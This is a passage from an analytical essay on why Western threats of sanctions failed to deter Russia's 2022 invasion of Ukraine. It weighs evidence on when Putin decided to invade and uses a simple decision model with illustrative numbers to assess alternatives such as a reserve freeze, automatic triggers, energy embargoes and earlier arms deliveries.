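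Her game also gives Ukraine no move, although she says Russia misjudged the Ukrainians' will to fight. The length of the war in her game depends on the defender's choice, but in February 2022 whether the war would be short depended first on whether Ukrainian troops could hold Kyiv.

Putin's choice of target also fits this game poorly, because the attacker in it keeps the defender passive by limiting what it tries to take. Biden's remark about a "minor incursion" had given Moscow reason to think that a smaller attack might divide the allies, but Putin chose the largest one available. He may have thought that a fast attack would keep the West passive as well as a limited one would, or he may have wanted Ukraine badly enough to accept a harsher response. Kulakevich allows for the second possibility when she says that Moscow found the status quo unacceptable, but she still gives the status quo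 a payoff of zero. In the decision rule, an unacceptable status quo would be a large loss from waiting (L).

Her central idea still holds if the attacker acts on a guess about how long the war will last. It then amounts to the calculation described in the previous section, where a leader attacks because he expects to win before the severe sanctions arrive.

### Sanctions "in any case"

The threat's effect also depended on what Putin thought would happen if he did not attack. On 18 February 2022, after talks in Moscow with President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, he told reporters, "Sanctions will be imposed in any case." He said that if the West had no reason, it would find one, because its real aim was to slow the development of Russia and Belarus. Armedia's *West Will Introduce Sanctions Against Russia in Any Case, Putin Says* reports the statement, citing the Russian news agency TASS.

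If Putin meant this, the West had failed to convince him that it would withhold sanctions if he did not invade. But he had reasons to say it even if he did not believe it. He was still denying that he planned to invade, and had told Scholz three days earlier that Russia would not attack, so he needed another explanation for the sanctions the West was preparing. By making the claim, he also told Russians in advance that any hardship would be the West's fault.

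Russia's experience gave some support to the claim that the West would always find a pretext for sanctions. Since 2014 Western governments had imposed sanctions over poisonings, election interference and hacking as well as Ukraine, and the EU had extended its main measures every time they came up for renewal. To Moscow, it could easily have looked as though the West was keeping the sanctions and changing its reasons for them. But these sanctions all followed things that Western governments believed Russia had done, so they do not show that the West would invent a pretext. In 2021 the United States also waived sanctions on the company behind Nord Stream 2, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold Russia back whatever it did.

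Putin said the same day that Russia and Belarus were taking joint financial measures to reduce the impact of sanctions (TASS's *Sanctions geared to complicate situation in Russia and Belarus*). This shows he expected sanctions, but he would have expected them just as much if he had already decided to attack.

Putin probably half believed his claim that the West would impose sanctions whatever Russia did. He had good grounds to expect the West to keep its existing sanctions and add similar ones from time to time. He had no similar reason to expect blocking sanctions on Russia's largest banks or a freeze of its reserves if he sent his army home. His statement did not distinguish between these two kinds of sanctions.

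The distinction matters a great deal for q0, the chance of sanctions even if the leader does not attack. The doubtful leader from the earlier examples attacks unless the added cost of sanctions is above 30. The threat of sanctions cannot deter him if he thinks the same severe sanctions are certain whether or not he attacks.

Suppose instead that he expects mild sanctions, a loss of 15, if he holds back, and is sure that an attack will bring severe sanctions, a loss of 60. Attacking adds 60 − 15 = 45 to his losses, so he is still deterred. The threat can still deter him even if he believes some sanctions are inevitable, as long as he is certain that an attack will bring much worse ones.

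If a leader expects mild sanctions whether or not he attacks, the threat of sanctions deters him less, especially if he already doubts that the West will impose severe ones. In the example based on the lessons of 2014, the expected cost of sanctions after an attack was 24. If the mild sanctions are coming anyway, the attack adds only 24 − 15 = 9. He would then hold back only if he put the chance of severe sanctions above two in three, instead of one in three.

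## Was Putin open to deterrence at all?

A threat works best on a leader who is still making up his mind. Western governments delivered their first warning in early November 2021. If Putin had already decided on war by then, they had to get him to reverse a decision, which is much harder than preventing one. Proposed dates for his decision range from early 2020 to February 2022.

### When did he decide?

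The earliest date for Putin's decision to invade comes from CIA analysts who reviewed the evidence after the invasion. According to The Guardian's 2026 reconstruction, as carried by Taipei Times, some of them thought the first half of 2020 most likely, though the agency never established the date for certain. In those months Putin changed the constitution so that he could stay in power beyond 2024. He then spent much of the pandemic in isolation, reading Russian history and thinking about his own place in it. That summer a violent crackdown on protests in Belarus left President Lukashenko more dependent on Moscow, which made it possible to attack Kyiv from Belarusian territory. At about the same time, Russian agents poisoned Alexei Navalny, the one opposition politician who might have rallied mass support.

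The analysts found this pattern in hindsight, and their account cites no order, document or witness from 2020. Putin could have extended his rule and had a rival poisoned without planning a war. The Belarusian protests and the poisoning also came in August, after the supposed decision to invade, so they are at least as consistent with a later decision.

According to the same reconstruction, in December 2021 the United States and Britain had a fairly clear picture of Russia's war plan but no solid evidence of a political decision to carry it out. American officials similarly told The Intercept (2022) that the CIA had concluded in classified reports in December and January that Putin had not yet committed himself. One official described him as "putting in place pieces for an invasion" while keeping his options open.

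Washington was not sure until February that Putin had decided to invade. On 17 February Biden said there was "every indication" of an attack within days, and Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that American officials believed Putin had just about made up his mind. According to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, American officials soon had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, and Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided on war.

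Putin may have made the decision before it became visible to U.S. intelligence in February. The officials would not tell The Intercept what intelligence they had relied on, and several former officials doubted that Washington could read Putin's own communications. They thought it had probably intercepted messages among the growing number of people he had to inform as he issued orders. Those messages would not have revealed a decision he was keeping to himself.

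SWP argues that Putin changed his mind late. In its view, he massed troops in 2021 to frighten the West into making Ukraine accept Russia's version of the Minsk agreements, and decided to invade only in December or January. As evidence, it cites his dealings with Western leaders that winter, including a promise to Macron not to recognise the separatist republics and a statement to Scholz on 15 February that he did not plan to attack. It adds that his advisers seemed surprised at the Security Council meeting of 21 February, and that Ukrainian forces reportedly captured Russian tactical maps dated 18 January, which would be late for a long-prepared operation.

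Most of this evidence is weak. Putin would have given Macron and Scholz the same assurances if he had been preparing a surprise attack. If he had chosen war by the end of January, both assurances were false when he gave them. His advisers would have been surprised even by an old plan, because he had kept it from them. The maps are better evidence, but they show only when the army prepared its units. A small group could have decided to invade months earlier.

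Some facts also suggest that Putin was not purely bluffing. In the autumn, Pentagon analysts warned that the deployment was larger and more expensive than a bluff required. By early January, American intelligence had details of a planned airborne landing at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, a plot to assassinate Zelenskyy, and lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute. Secret lists would have added nothing to a bluff, which depends on what the other side can see.

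The evidence best fits a decision that firmed up over many months, as Mazarr and colleagues found such decisions usually do. Putin was probably leaning towards war by the autumn of 2021 but could still have called it off until February. If so, the Western threats came late but could still have influenced him.

### What Burns heard in Moscow

The closest thing to a direct record of Putin's response to the threat comes from Burns's mission in November 2021. RealClearHistory's *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Putin complained about an American warship and did not try to deny that he was preparing an invasion. He calmly listed his grievances about American disregard for Russia's security and told Burns that Ukraine was not a real country.

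Burns also had three combative meetings with Putin's top security officials. Massicot, a specialist on the Russian military, describes one in which Burns and the American ambassador, John Sullivan, met Nikolai Patrushev, a very hawkish adviser to Putin. The Americans said they knew about the invasion plans and that the West would respond with severe consequences. Patrushev looked them in the eye but said nothing about an invasion. Burns took him to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted.

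When Burns returned to Washington, Biden asked him whether Putin was going to invade, and Burns recalled answering "Yes." Massicot makes the stronger claim that Burns and Sullivan told Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. The Taipei Times describes Burns's answer as a gut feeling, and the CIA, which he led, kept reporting for another two months that Putin had not decided.

Putin's failure to deny the plan is weak evidence that he meant to carry it out. He would not have denied it if he were bluffing either, because a threat to invade wins concessions only if the other side believes it. It is more informative that, in these accounts, neither Putin nor Patrushev responded to the economic warning by asking what the consequences would be or offering anything to avoid them. If Burns read Patrushev correctly, Patrushev was confident of a military victory even when threatened with economic punishment.

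Putin was no more interested in bargaining three months later. In their last call before the war, on 12 February, Biden found him steely and unwilling to consider any offer to negotiate.

### The case that the stakes were too high

Samuel Charap, a Russia analyst at RAND, made this argument bluntly to Wadhams: "There's no level of economic pain that makes losing Ukraine tolerable for Putin." He added that the issue was existential for Russia but not for the United States.

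Putin had said publicly how much Ukraine mattered to him. In July 2021, four months before Burns's visit, he published a long essay that traced Ukrainian history from the ninth century and argued that "true sovereignty of Ukraine is possible only in partnership with Russia". At the House Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on Annual Worldwide Threats* (2022), Burns described Putin's wish to control Ukraine as a matter of "deep personal conviction".

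The essay is useful evidence because Putin wrote it before the West had threatened him over this invasion. It shows that he did not accept Ukraine's right to choose its own alliances, but it can't show what losses he was willing to accept to prevent that choice, since leaders often claim things they never fight for.

Drezner suggests that Putin might have been unwilling to wait because his chance to influence Ukraine was shrinking. Taking Crimea and part of Donbas had won him territory but turned the rest of Ukraine towards the West, and Ukraine's fairly robust democracy challenged his own autocratic rule. Drezner therefore thinks it unlikely that any purely economic threat would have deterred him, however accurately the West had signalled it. Burns likewise said, in an interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), that by the autumn of 2021 Putin had convinced himself that his "strategic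 window was closing". He also said Putin thought control of Ukraine essential to Russia's future as a great power and to his own as a great leader.

In the decision rule, the essay is evidence of a large V, the value of winning, while the closing window implies a large L, the loss from waiting. L does more to explain the timing. Putin told Burns in 2008 that Ukraine was not even a real country, yet he did not try to take Kyiv until 2022. A desire he had held for that long cannot by itself explain why he attacked when he did. Something else must have changed, perhaps a growing fear of losing Ukraine or a growing belief that he could win.

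### The case that he miscalculated

Burns himself told the House Intelligence Committee that Putin had gone to war on four assumptions:

- Ukraine was weak and easily intimidated.
- France and Germany were averse to risk and distracted, France by an election and Germany by a change of chancellor.
- Russia's large reserves had made its economy proof against sanctions.
- Russia's modernised army could win quickly at minimal cost.

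All four concern the invasion's chance of success or its consequences for Russia. A leader determined to invade whatever the consequences would not need to believe them, though he might still welcome them. At the same hearing Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said that Putin had probably anticipated many of the sanctions when he weighed the consequences of invading. She said he had not foreseen how far the West would go to stop him from reducing their effect, or that so many private companies would leave. These are judgements by American intelligence and not a record of Putin's thinking, but they suggest that he took sanctions into account and underestimated the harm they would do.

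Moscow's estimate of Ukrainian resistance was even less accurate. According to Russian assessments that a Western intelligence service obtained, Moscow thought only 10% of Ukrainians would fight an invasion and the rest would either support a Russian takeover or grudgingly accept it. But in the telephone poll taken that February, more than half of Ukrainians said they were ready to resist.

Even the Russian estimate was a poor argument for the plan. If one Ukrainian in ten resisted, that meant about four million people, and European intelligence services thought the Russian force was far too small to overcome them. They concluded that Putin, whom they considered largely rational, would not attack. They were right about the force but wrongly assumed that Putin saw the same risk. It is not known whether he ever saw the Russian estimate or asked what it implied.

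The invasion plan is better evidence of Putin's confidence than any survey. Burns said it depended on seizing Kyiv within two days, which fits the troops' small stocks of food and fuel. According to Taipei Times, Russian forces left Ukraine's power and mobile networks largely intact because the army expected to control most of the country within days and wanted an easier occupation. On the day of the invasion, Putin told Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, "It'll be over in a few weeks."

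A determined leader who expected a hard fight would have prepared for one. High stakes might explain why Putin attacked, but they cannot explain why he attacked with so few supplies and spared networks his enemy could use.

Putin's secrecy helped such errors go uncorrected. Burns told CBS News that only three or four people around Putin knew of the plan, and that they reinforced one another's mistakes. Russian sources quoted by Taipei Times say that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, and Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin official in charge of Ukraine policy, did not know. The central bank apparently did not know either. Andrey Kortunov, a member of a Kremlin panel of foreign policy advisers, said after the invasion that he had long thought such an operation was not feasible.

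However, Putin did hear some warnings. Herman Gref briefed him on sanctions a month before the war, and a source close to Kozak says that Kozak told Putin on 21 February that an invasion would be a disaster. Kozak did not know whether Putin was planning a limited operation or a full invasion, and the story makes Kozak look good now that the war has gone badly. If it is true, it is consistent with Putin having stopped listening, either because he cared too much about Ukraine or because he had already decided. Secrecy may have been a result of his determination as well as a cause of his mistakes, since a leader who doesn't want objections has a reason to tell few people.

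Flattery from a small circle cannot fully explain why Putin expected a quick victory, because American and British intelligence also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Their view was not entirely independent, though, because they had relied too much on the Russian army's own estimates of its strength. One American official said, "The system encourages them to make things sound better than they are."

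### What each account implies for the decision rule

The two accounts are compatible, because high stakes and overconfidence reinforce each other. The decision rule assumes that a leader who attacks avoids L, the loss from waiting, even if his attack fails. That assumption is reasonable if L is the embarrassment of backing down, but wrong if L is the loss of Ukraine to the West, because a failed invasion would speed up that loss. Burns told the House committee that Russian aggression since 2014 had created much of Ukraine's strong sense of nationhood.

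Suppose, then, that a failed attack also costs the leader L. If he attacks, he can expect pV − (1 − p)L − W − qS. If he waits, he can expect −L − q0S, as before. He attacks if the first is greater than the second, which rearranges to:

**p(V + L) − W > (q − q0)S**

The stakes, V + L, are now multiplied by p, his estimated chance of winning. The table uses this version to show the added cost needed to deter him, again with invented numbers. Winning is worth 100, the war costs 20, and the sanctions cost 60 and are certain to be imposed if he attacks, and only then.

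| Loss from waiting (L) | Chance of winning, as he sees it (p) | Cost needed to deter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 79 | Attack |
| 10 | 0.3 | 13 | No attack |
| 100 | 0.9 | 160 | Attack |
| 100 | 0.3 | 40 | No attack |

With these numbers, the decision to attack depends on how confident the leader is of winning. A leader who expects an easy win attacks even if he could safely wait. One who expects to fail holds back even if he thinks he is losing Ukraine, and would attack only if L exceeded about 167, far more than winning is worth to him. In reality he would be even more cautious, because someone who expects a hard fight also expects the war to cost more than 20.

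Different numbers would give different results, and nobody can measure how much Ukraine was worth to Putin. But Charap's claim holds only if L was so large that Putin would have attacked even if he had expected to fail. The essay and the closing window suggest that L was large, but not that large. The invasion plan is direct evidence that p was very high. Most likely, Putin cared enough about Ukraine to take a serious risk, but did not think the invasion was risky.

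### Is "undeterrable" just another word for "not deterred"?

The claim that Putin could not be deterred doesn't explain the invasion if the invasion is the only evidence for it. If he had sent his troops home in February 2022, many people would have credited the threat of sanctions and dismissed his 2021 essay on Ukraine as rhetoric.

The claim is not entirely circular, because people made versions of it before the invasion, including many of the American officials who spoke to Wadhams. But they were judging only the sanctions that Western governments were prepared to threaten. European intelligence services had the same information about Russian troops but concluded that Putin would not attack, so the evidence available before the war was compatible with both views.

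A fairer test is whether Putin held back on other occasions when the consequences looked serious. In April 2021, after the first build-up, Biden phoned him to urge de-escalation and offered a summit. Putin then gave a milder speech than American intelligence had feared, and the next day the army announced that its exercises were over. The Guardian's reconstruction says that he had already chosen a non-diplomatic solution by the June summit. It offers little proof, though some troops and equipment did stay near the border. Putin may have been open to a deal that spring, or he may have accepted the prestige of a summit while he prepared for war.

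Threats may have helped deter Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In late 2022 Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and warned of serious consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon of any kind. Burns thought that both Naryshkin and Putin understood. Russia has not used one in Ukraine, but Putin may never have meant to, and China and India also made their opposition clear. At most, the episode suggests that he could still respond to threats during a war that mattered greatly to him, but it doesn't show that he would have responded to the threat of sanctions.

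Burns rejected the idea that Putin was beyond reason. PBS reported that when a congressman asked Burns whether Putin was "crazy", he answered that Putin had become insulated and hardened in his views, which made him "extremely difficult to deal with".

Putin might have stayed out of the war had he known what it would be like, even though he did not stop once he found out. Within weeks of invading, he learned that Ukraine would fight and that the sanctions were harsher than he had expected. Haines had predicted that he would persist, telling Congress that he saw the war as one he must not lose. But making a leader end a war (compellence) is harder than deterring him from starting one. By March 2022 Putin had staked his reputation on victory and lost thousands of soldiers, and a retreat would have exposed his mistake.

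## Would a different sanctions threat have worked?

Putin might have held back if he had foreseen how the war would go and what sanctions would follow, so critics have asked whether Western governments could have made a more effective threat. Any answer is counterfactual and cannot be tested, but each proposal can be assessed by asking which of Putin's beliefs it would have changed and whether the governments concerned could have agreed to it.

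### Sanctions before the attack

At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, Zelensky urged Western governments to impose sanctions immediately, asking, "What are you waiting for?" (Cohen and Sanger 2022, *President Zelensky criticizes the allied response to Russia's buildup*). Biden had said the day before that Putin had decided to invade. In Defense One's *What Are You Waiting For?* (2022), Zelensky challenges the Americans on that warning, asking whether they were telling him that war was 100% certain within days. If it was, threatening sanctions could do little to prevent it.

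The US Senate had been arguing about the same question since January. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed immediate sanctions on the company behind Nord Stream 2. The Senate voted 55 to 44 for his bill on 13 January, but it needed 60 votes to pass. Bob Menendez, the Democratic chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a bill requiring heavy sanctions if Russia attacked. Senators from both parties then tried and failed to agree on a version that would impose some sanctions before any attack. After Russia ordered troops into Donbas, Menendez wanted the "overwhelming amount" of sanctions imposed at once (Sink 2022, *I don't know what we need to wait for*).

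Blinken argued that sanctions stop deterring once the West imposes them. That is true of a full package but less clearly true of a partial one, because the first sanctions may convince the target that the rest will follow.

The doubtful leader from the earlier examples attacks unless the threat of sanctions adds more than 30 to his expected costs. The full package would cost him 60, but he thinks it only 45% likely, so the threat adds 27 and he attacks. Suppose the sender now imposes sanctions that cost him 10 and keeps them in place whatever he does. The sender can then threaten only the remaining 50. If the first step persuades him that the rest is 70% likely, the threat adds 35 and he holds back. If it raises his estimate only to 50%, the threat adds 25, less than before, and he still attacks.

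More generally, let S be the cost of the full package and s the cost of the part that the sender imposes early. Let q be the chance he gives the full package beforehand, and q′ the chance he gives the remainder afterwards. Early sanctions strengthen the threat only if

**q′(S − s) > qS**

A government that imposes some sanctions before an invasion can strengthen its threat by promising to lift them if the troops go home, since the leader would then lose that relief by attacking. But he has to believe the promise, and Putin had reason to doubt it because the EU had been renewing its sanctions on Russia for almost eight years.

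Early sanctions are more likely to raise q′ if they visibly cost the sender something, as stopping Nord Stream 2 did. A State Department official told the Financial Times that Germany's decision showed other Europeans that "sacred cows would have to be sacrificed" (*The New Era of Financial Warfare*, 2022). If Germany had announced in December that it would stop the pipeline unless Russia withdrew its troops, Moscow would have had better reason to believe the other threats. Cruz's bill targeted the same pipeline, but Washington would have been imposing the cost on Germany, and a quarrel between the two would have made joint sanctions look less likely.

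Sanctions on individuals cost the West little, and they may not have worried the people who mattered. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Moscow Center, quoted in the Press Herald, wrote shortly before the invasion that the hard-liners around Putin were already under sanctions and stood to benefit from a deeper break with the West.

The small sanctions package of 22 February probably weakened the threat. On 2 February Peter Harrell, by then a White House aide, had promised a "start high stay high" approach. Three weeks later the United States began with two banks, one of which had been under restrictions since 2014. Brian O'Toole, a former Treasury sanctions official, said he feared Putin might conclude that the West did not have "the stomach to follow through". Russia attacked on 24 February. The episode is a poor test of early sanctions in general, because Russian commanders probably already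 had their orders when the package was announced.

Imposing sanctions before an attack was also politically difficult. Several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade, and would have had to punish it for something they did not expect it to do. Putin could have presented early sanctions as proof that sanctions would come "in any case".

### Did anyone plan the reserve freeze?

Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official, argues that Western leaders would have had a much better chance of preventing the invasion if they had committed in advance to the sanctions they eventually imposed. He makes this argument in *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an essay adapted from his book *Chokepoints*, and is thinking mainly of the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves. In March 2022 he told Varadarajan, in *The West's Economic War Plan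 Against Russia*, that the Kremlin probably considered the central bank "too big to sanction".

Participants' accounts suggest that American officials had considered a freeze before the invasion but had not agreed on a plan for one. Daleep Singh, who designed the American sanctions, began work in early November 2021 by looking for areas where Western strengths met Russian weaknesses. He identified technology, foreign capital and the dominance of the dollar, according to a New Yorker article by Benjamin Wallace-Wells, reproduced by Low (2022) in *How Economic Sanctions On Russia Were Designed To Be the Most Severe*. Washington had sanctioned Iran's central bank and in 2014 had briefly discussed doing the same to Russia's.

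The United States needed its allies to take part, since Russia could otherwise use European and Japanese banks. A senior American official told Wallace-Wells that it was important to raise the idea "at the right moment" and that "We almost had to wait until there was an emotional valence." The Americans held back the measure most likely to surprise Putin because they thought their allies would not accept it before an invasion.

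Fishman writes that no one on either side of the Atlantic had thoroughly vetted the option. The Financial Times reports that planning before the war had concentrated on which banks to remove from SWIFT, and that the freeze came out of 72 hours of diplomacy after the attack. Even then, Janet Yellen, the US Treasury secretary, hesitated because she feared that other countries would move away from the dollar. A telephone call from Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister and a former head of the European Central Bank, persuaded her. Stephanie Baker, a Bloomberg journalist, gives a similar account in her book *Punishing Putin* (2024), according to The American Conservative's review, *The U.S. Hurt Itself With Russia Sanctions*.

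Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the idea. In the New Yorker's account, Singh and Bjoern Seibert, the European Commission president's chief of staff, saw the opportunity together the day after the invasion. The Financial Times reports that Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent Washington a written proposal within hours of the attack, and that Draghi pushed the idea at an EU summit that night. Officials have a motive to claim credit for a successful idea, but in every account, governments took it up together only after Russia had invaded.

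Singh later made the threat sound more complete than it had been. In written testimony to the US Senate, *Statement by Daleep Singh* (2023), he said the allies had unleashed "the full arsenal of sanctions we warned Putin about". Yet when an interviewer asked him in CBS News' *Economic shock and awe* why the administration had not announced the specific measures, he said only that it had signalled as clearly as it could that the sanctions would be the most severe ever imposed on Russia. He also said he did not think Putin had planned for the loss of the central bank's reserves.

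The United States could not have filled this gap by making a precise threat alone. Russia held only about a tenth of its reserves in dollars and far more in euros. Fishman's proposal therefore required European governments to promise in January what they agreed to only after the shock of the invasion in late February.

### The price of announcing it

Even if the allies had agreed on a freeze in time, they would have had to announce it to deter Putin, which would have given Russia time to move its money. An EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow was already placing orders during the weekend of the freeze, so the measures had to be ready before markets opened on Monday.

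Russia would have had trouble moving all the money, though. Wally Adeyemo, Yellen's deputy, said Washington knew that Russia "really couldn't find another convertible currency". It could have bought more gold and yuan, but both are harder to use in a crisis, so escaping the freeze would have weakened Russia's own financial defences. Very large sales would also have been hard to hide, and might have convinced the sceptics in Paris and Berlin that a war was coming.

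Suppose the doubtful leader expects to lose 24 from the other sanctions, as in the example based on the lessons of 2014, and would lose another 30 if all his exposed reserves were frozen. If the sender announces a freeze and he thinks it 50% likely, he expects to lose 24 + 15 = 39 by attacking, which deters him. If he can first move half the reserves to safety without loss, he expects to lose 24 + 7.5 = 31.5, which is still just enough to deter him. If he can move two-thirds, he expects to lose only 29, so he attacks, and the sender has also lost most of its best punishment.

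An announcement made sense if preventing the war mattered more than punishing Russia afterwards. It was a much worse choice for officials who already expected Putin to attack, as many of the Americans did.

Publishing a precise list of sanctions strengthens a threat only when the senders have agreed to more than the target expects, because the target can also see what they left out. Singh came closest to publishing such a list on 22 February, when he said that Washington was ready to act against Russia's two largest banks, which held almost $750 billion in assets, and to impose export controls. The package that the allies had prepared, and announced on 24 February, left out SWIFT, the central bank and most of the energy trade. A. Wess Mitchell, a State Department official under Trump, called it "astonishingly weak" and said markets had already priced in something similar. Publishing that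 package in December might have reassured Putin.

### An automatic trigger

An automatic trigger would have dealt with a different weakness, the need to agree on sanctions after the attack. The allies would have adopted the package in advance, and it would have taken effect if Russian forces crossed a defined line.

The EU's unanimity rule shows why this might have helped. If each of the 27 member governments were 97% likely to approve severe sanctions, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would approve would be about 44% (0.97^27). Governments influence one another, so the actual risk of a veto is smaller than this calculation implies, but an attacker could still hope that one of the 27 would block the sanctions. The EU's recent sanctions on Belarus had also ended up much weaker than intended because member states sought exemptions for their industries.

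A believable trigger could deter the doubtful leader. If it raises the chance of the full sanctions package, which would do 60 in harm, from 45% to 90%, the expected harm doubles from 27 to 54, well above the 30 needed to deter him. It would not stop the confident leader, because deterring him takes 80 and even certain sanctions would do only 60.

However, the EU would still have had to agree unanimously to set the trigger, in calmer conditions than those after the invasion. A senior American official told Wallace-Wells that European politics "just did a one-eighty" after the invasion, because people were watching Russia bomb a European city every night on the news. In January Hungary was openly hostile to sanctions and Germany would not commit itself on Nord Stream 2. An early vote would probably have either failed publicly, which would have encouraged Moscow, or produced a package weak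 enough for everyone to accept.

Even with an automatic sanctions package, each member state would still have had a veto if the members had to confirm unanimously that Russia had crossed the line. A truly automatic package would have taken effect on a specified event and stayed in force unless every member voted to stop it. Any single government could then have kept the sanctions in place, which would have made cautious governments reluctant to accept such a rule.

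The allies would also have had to decide which Russian action would trigger the sanctions. Johnson had promised automatic sanctions as soon as the first Russian "toe-cap" crossed into Ukraine, but when Russia moved into Donbas, Britain sanctioned only five banks and three wealthy businessmen. If the allies had imposed all their sanctions at that point, they would have had no new ones left to deter an attack on Kyiv. Reserving the sanctions for an attack on Kyiv would have signaled to Moscow that it could move into Donbas with little punishment.

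A threat of some sanctions for a smaller attack, with most reserved for a larger one, would have suited the situation better. John Smith, who once ran the US Treasury's sanctions office, told Press Herald, speaking of sanctions in general, that they would probably not keep Putin out of the breakaway republics but could affect how far he went.

### Oil and gas

According to The Strategy Bridge's *Does Economic Deterrence Work?*, oil and gas revenue supplied almost 45% of Russia's federal budget, and Europe bought over 60% of Russia's oil exports. A believable threat to stop buying would have targeted the income Russia used to recover from the other sanctions. Silicon Continent argues that leaving energy exports open prevented the financial sanctions from causing the intended collapse. Fishman puts Russia's 2022 oil export income at $220 billion, not far short of the amount the West had frozen.

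An energy embargo would not have been enough by itself, because Russia could have drawn on its foreign reserves. Before the freeze on those reserves, an Atlantic Council analyst thought they could make up for the loss of all European energy sales for "several years". A freeze alone would have left Russia with its export income. A threat of both would therefore have been much more frightening than a threat of either alone.

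Sanctions on Russian energy would also have been very expensive for the countries imposing them. Singh told the Senate that the West had an advantage over Russia in finance and technology, but that in energy each side depended on the other. In *Punishing Putin's pocketbook*, an interview published by The Insider, Baker calls energy the West's "Achilles heel". She says European leaders became willing to consider an oil embargo only after the discovery of the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. The Biden administration then feared that an embargo would raise petrol prices just before the midterm elections.

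An oil embargo could have increased Russia's revenue by raising prices. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $97 a barrel just before the invasion, and according to one forecast, sanctions could push it to $140. At that price, Russia could have lost 31% of its export volume and still earned as much as before, if it received the full increase. If an embargo had removed less than that, Russia would have earned more while European drivers paid more for fuel.

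The best evidence that Putin would not have believed a threat of tougher sanctions is how slowly Western governments acted after the invasion. They took almost ten months to cap the price of Russian oil, and the United States did not impose blocking sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers, until 22 October 2025.

Europe eventually managed with much less Russian gas. It bought liquefied gas from the United States and Qatar, and a warm winter reduced demand. But in January 2022 its leaders could not count on a warm winter, and Germany had no terminals for importing liquefied gas. To make the threat credible, Europe would have had to build terminals and fill its storage years earlier.

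### Making the invasion look harder

None of these changes to the sanctions would have corrected Putin's belief that he could win quickly. The West could have tried to change that belief by sending Ukraine more weapons sooner. Sanctions that are too small to stop a leader who expects an easy win may stop one who expects a long, hard war, as the earlier examples showed.

The Americans refused Ukraine's requests for weapons in November partly because they expected Russia to win the first phase of the war, and weapons seemed wasted on an army that would soon lose. But without them that army was less likely to hold out, and Moscow had less reason to expect that it would.

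There were better objections to sending arms. Ukrainian soldiers needed time to learn to use complex weapons, so weapons delivered in January would have helped less than weapons delivered a year earlier. A large, visible programme could also have provoked the attack. If Putin thought he was losing his chance to control Ukraine, the prospect of a much stronger Ukrainian army gave him a reason to invade before the weapons arrived. In the rule, arms reduce p, his chance of winning, but can raise L, his loss from waiting.

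More weapons would also not have deterred Putin unless he noticed them. He did not realise that Ukraine was already strong enough to hold Kyiv in February 2022. His generals would have found large deliveries of air-defence systems harder to ignore than an opinion poll. But Putin, who kept his plan from most of his advisers, might have dismissed that evidence too.

The other military option was to leave open whether Western troops would fight. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a Russia specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told Press Herald that if Putin was thinking of his legacy, nothing could have deterred him "besides the threat of military force". Biden had ruled out that threat early, and he later warned that even sending troops to evacuate Americans could lead to "world war".

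Silence about whether American troops would fight might have had some effect, because a war with the United States would have been so damaging. The confident leader attacks because he expects to lose only 60 from sanctions, and it would take an expected loss of 80 to deter him. If he thinks he would lose another 300 by fighting American forces, a 7% chance of that adds 21, which brings the total to 81 and deters him. But if sending troops was a genuine option, Washington would have been accepting a real risk of war between two nuclear powers. If it was not, Putin might have seen through the bluff, and Biden was fond of saying that "Big nations don't bluff." Uncertainty about troops might also have frightened the European governments whose support Biden needed for sanctions.

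Drezner suggested a less dangerous military threat. He told Press Herald shortly before the invasion that the administration should perhaps have put more emphasis on the NATO troops and weapons that would move closer to Russia's borders if it attacked. Officials made this threat but never said exactly what they would send. Its advantage was that NATO could carry it out on its own territory, but like sanctions, it was a punishment and did nothing to make Kyiv harder to take.

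### Which alternative had the best chance?

In a commentary published four days after the invasion, CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, suggested that the threat failed either because Putin was determined to invade whatever the consequences or because he underestimated the damage sanctions would do. A third possible reason is that he was confident of a quick victory. The table ranks the alternatives by how much of the failure each would have addressed, considering all three explanations. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that Putin would have believed the threat or noticed the change.

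| Alternative | If he underestimated the sanctions | If he expected an easy war | If he would accept any economic loss | Feasible that winter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More arms, much earlier | Some help, since a longer war made severe sanctions likelier | Most help | Some help, by making failure likelier | Only in part |
| 2. Silence about troops | Little help | Considerable help | Some help | Yes, but dangerous |
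| 3. A threat to energy sales and reserves together | Most help | Some help | None | No |
| 4. An automatic trigger | Considerable help | Little help | None | Unlikely |
| 5. A precise list including the freeze | Considerable help, less whatever Russia moved | Little help | None | Unlikely |
| 6. Some sanctions first | Some help if costly to the senders, harm if not | Little help | None | Yes |

Arms rank first because the invasion plan is strong evidence that Putin expected an easy war. If his main mistake was about sanctions, the combined threat to energy and reserves ranks first, followed by the trigger and the precise list. If he would have accepted any economic loss to control Ukraine, none of the four sanctions options would have worked. Only the military options, or a Western diplomatic offer that reduced what he thought he would lose by waiting, could have changed his mind.

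The options that were easiest to carry out in the winter of 2021–22 were mostly not the ones that would have helped most. The best realistic policy was probably to start sending substantial weapons to Ukraine after Russia's first build-up in April 2021, and to spend the following months persuading Germany to make a public, conditional commitment on Nord Stream 2. That would have made a Russian victory look less certain and sanctions more likely, which would have improved the odds of deterring Putin, though perhaps not to better than even.

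## How often do threats of sanctions succeed?

Any estimate of what might have deterred Putin rests on a single crisis. Political scientists have also counted how often threats of sanctions worked in hundreds of other disputes. The success rates they report look surprisingly high compared with the failure of 2022, but few of those disputes were about an invasion.

### The largest count

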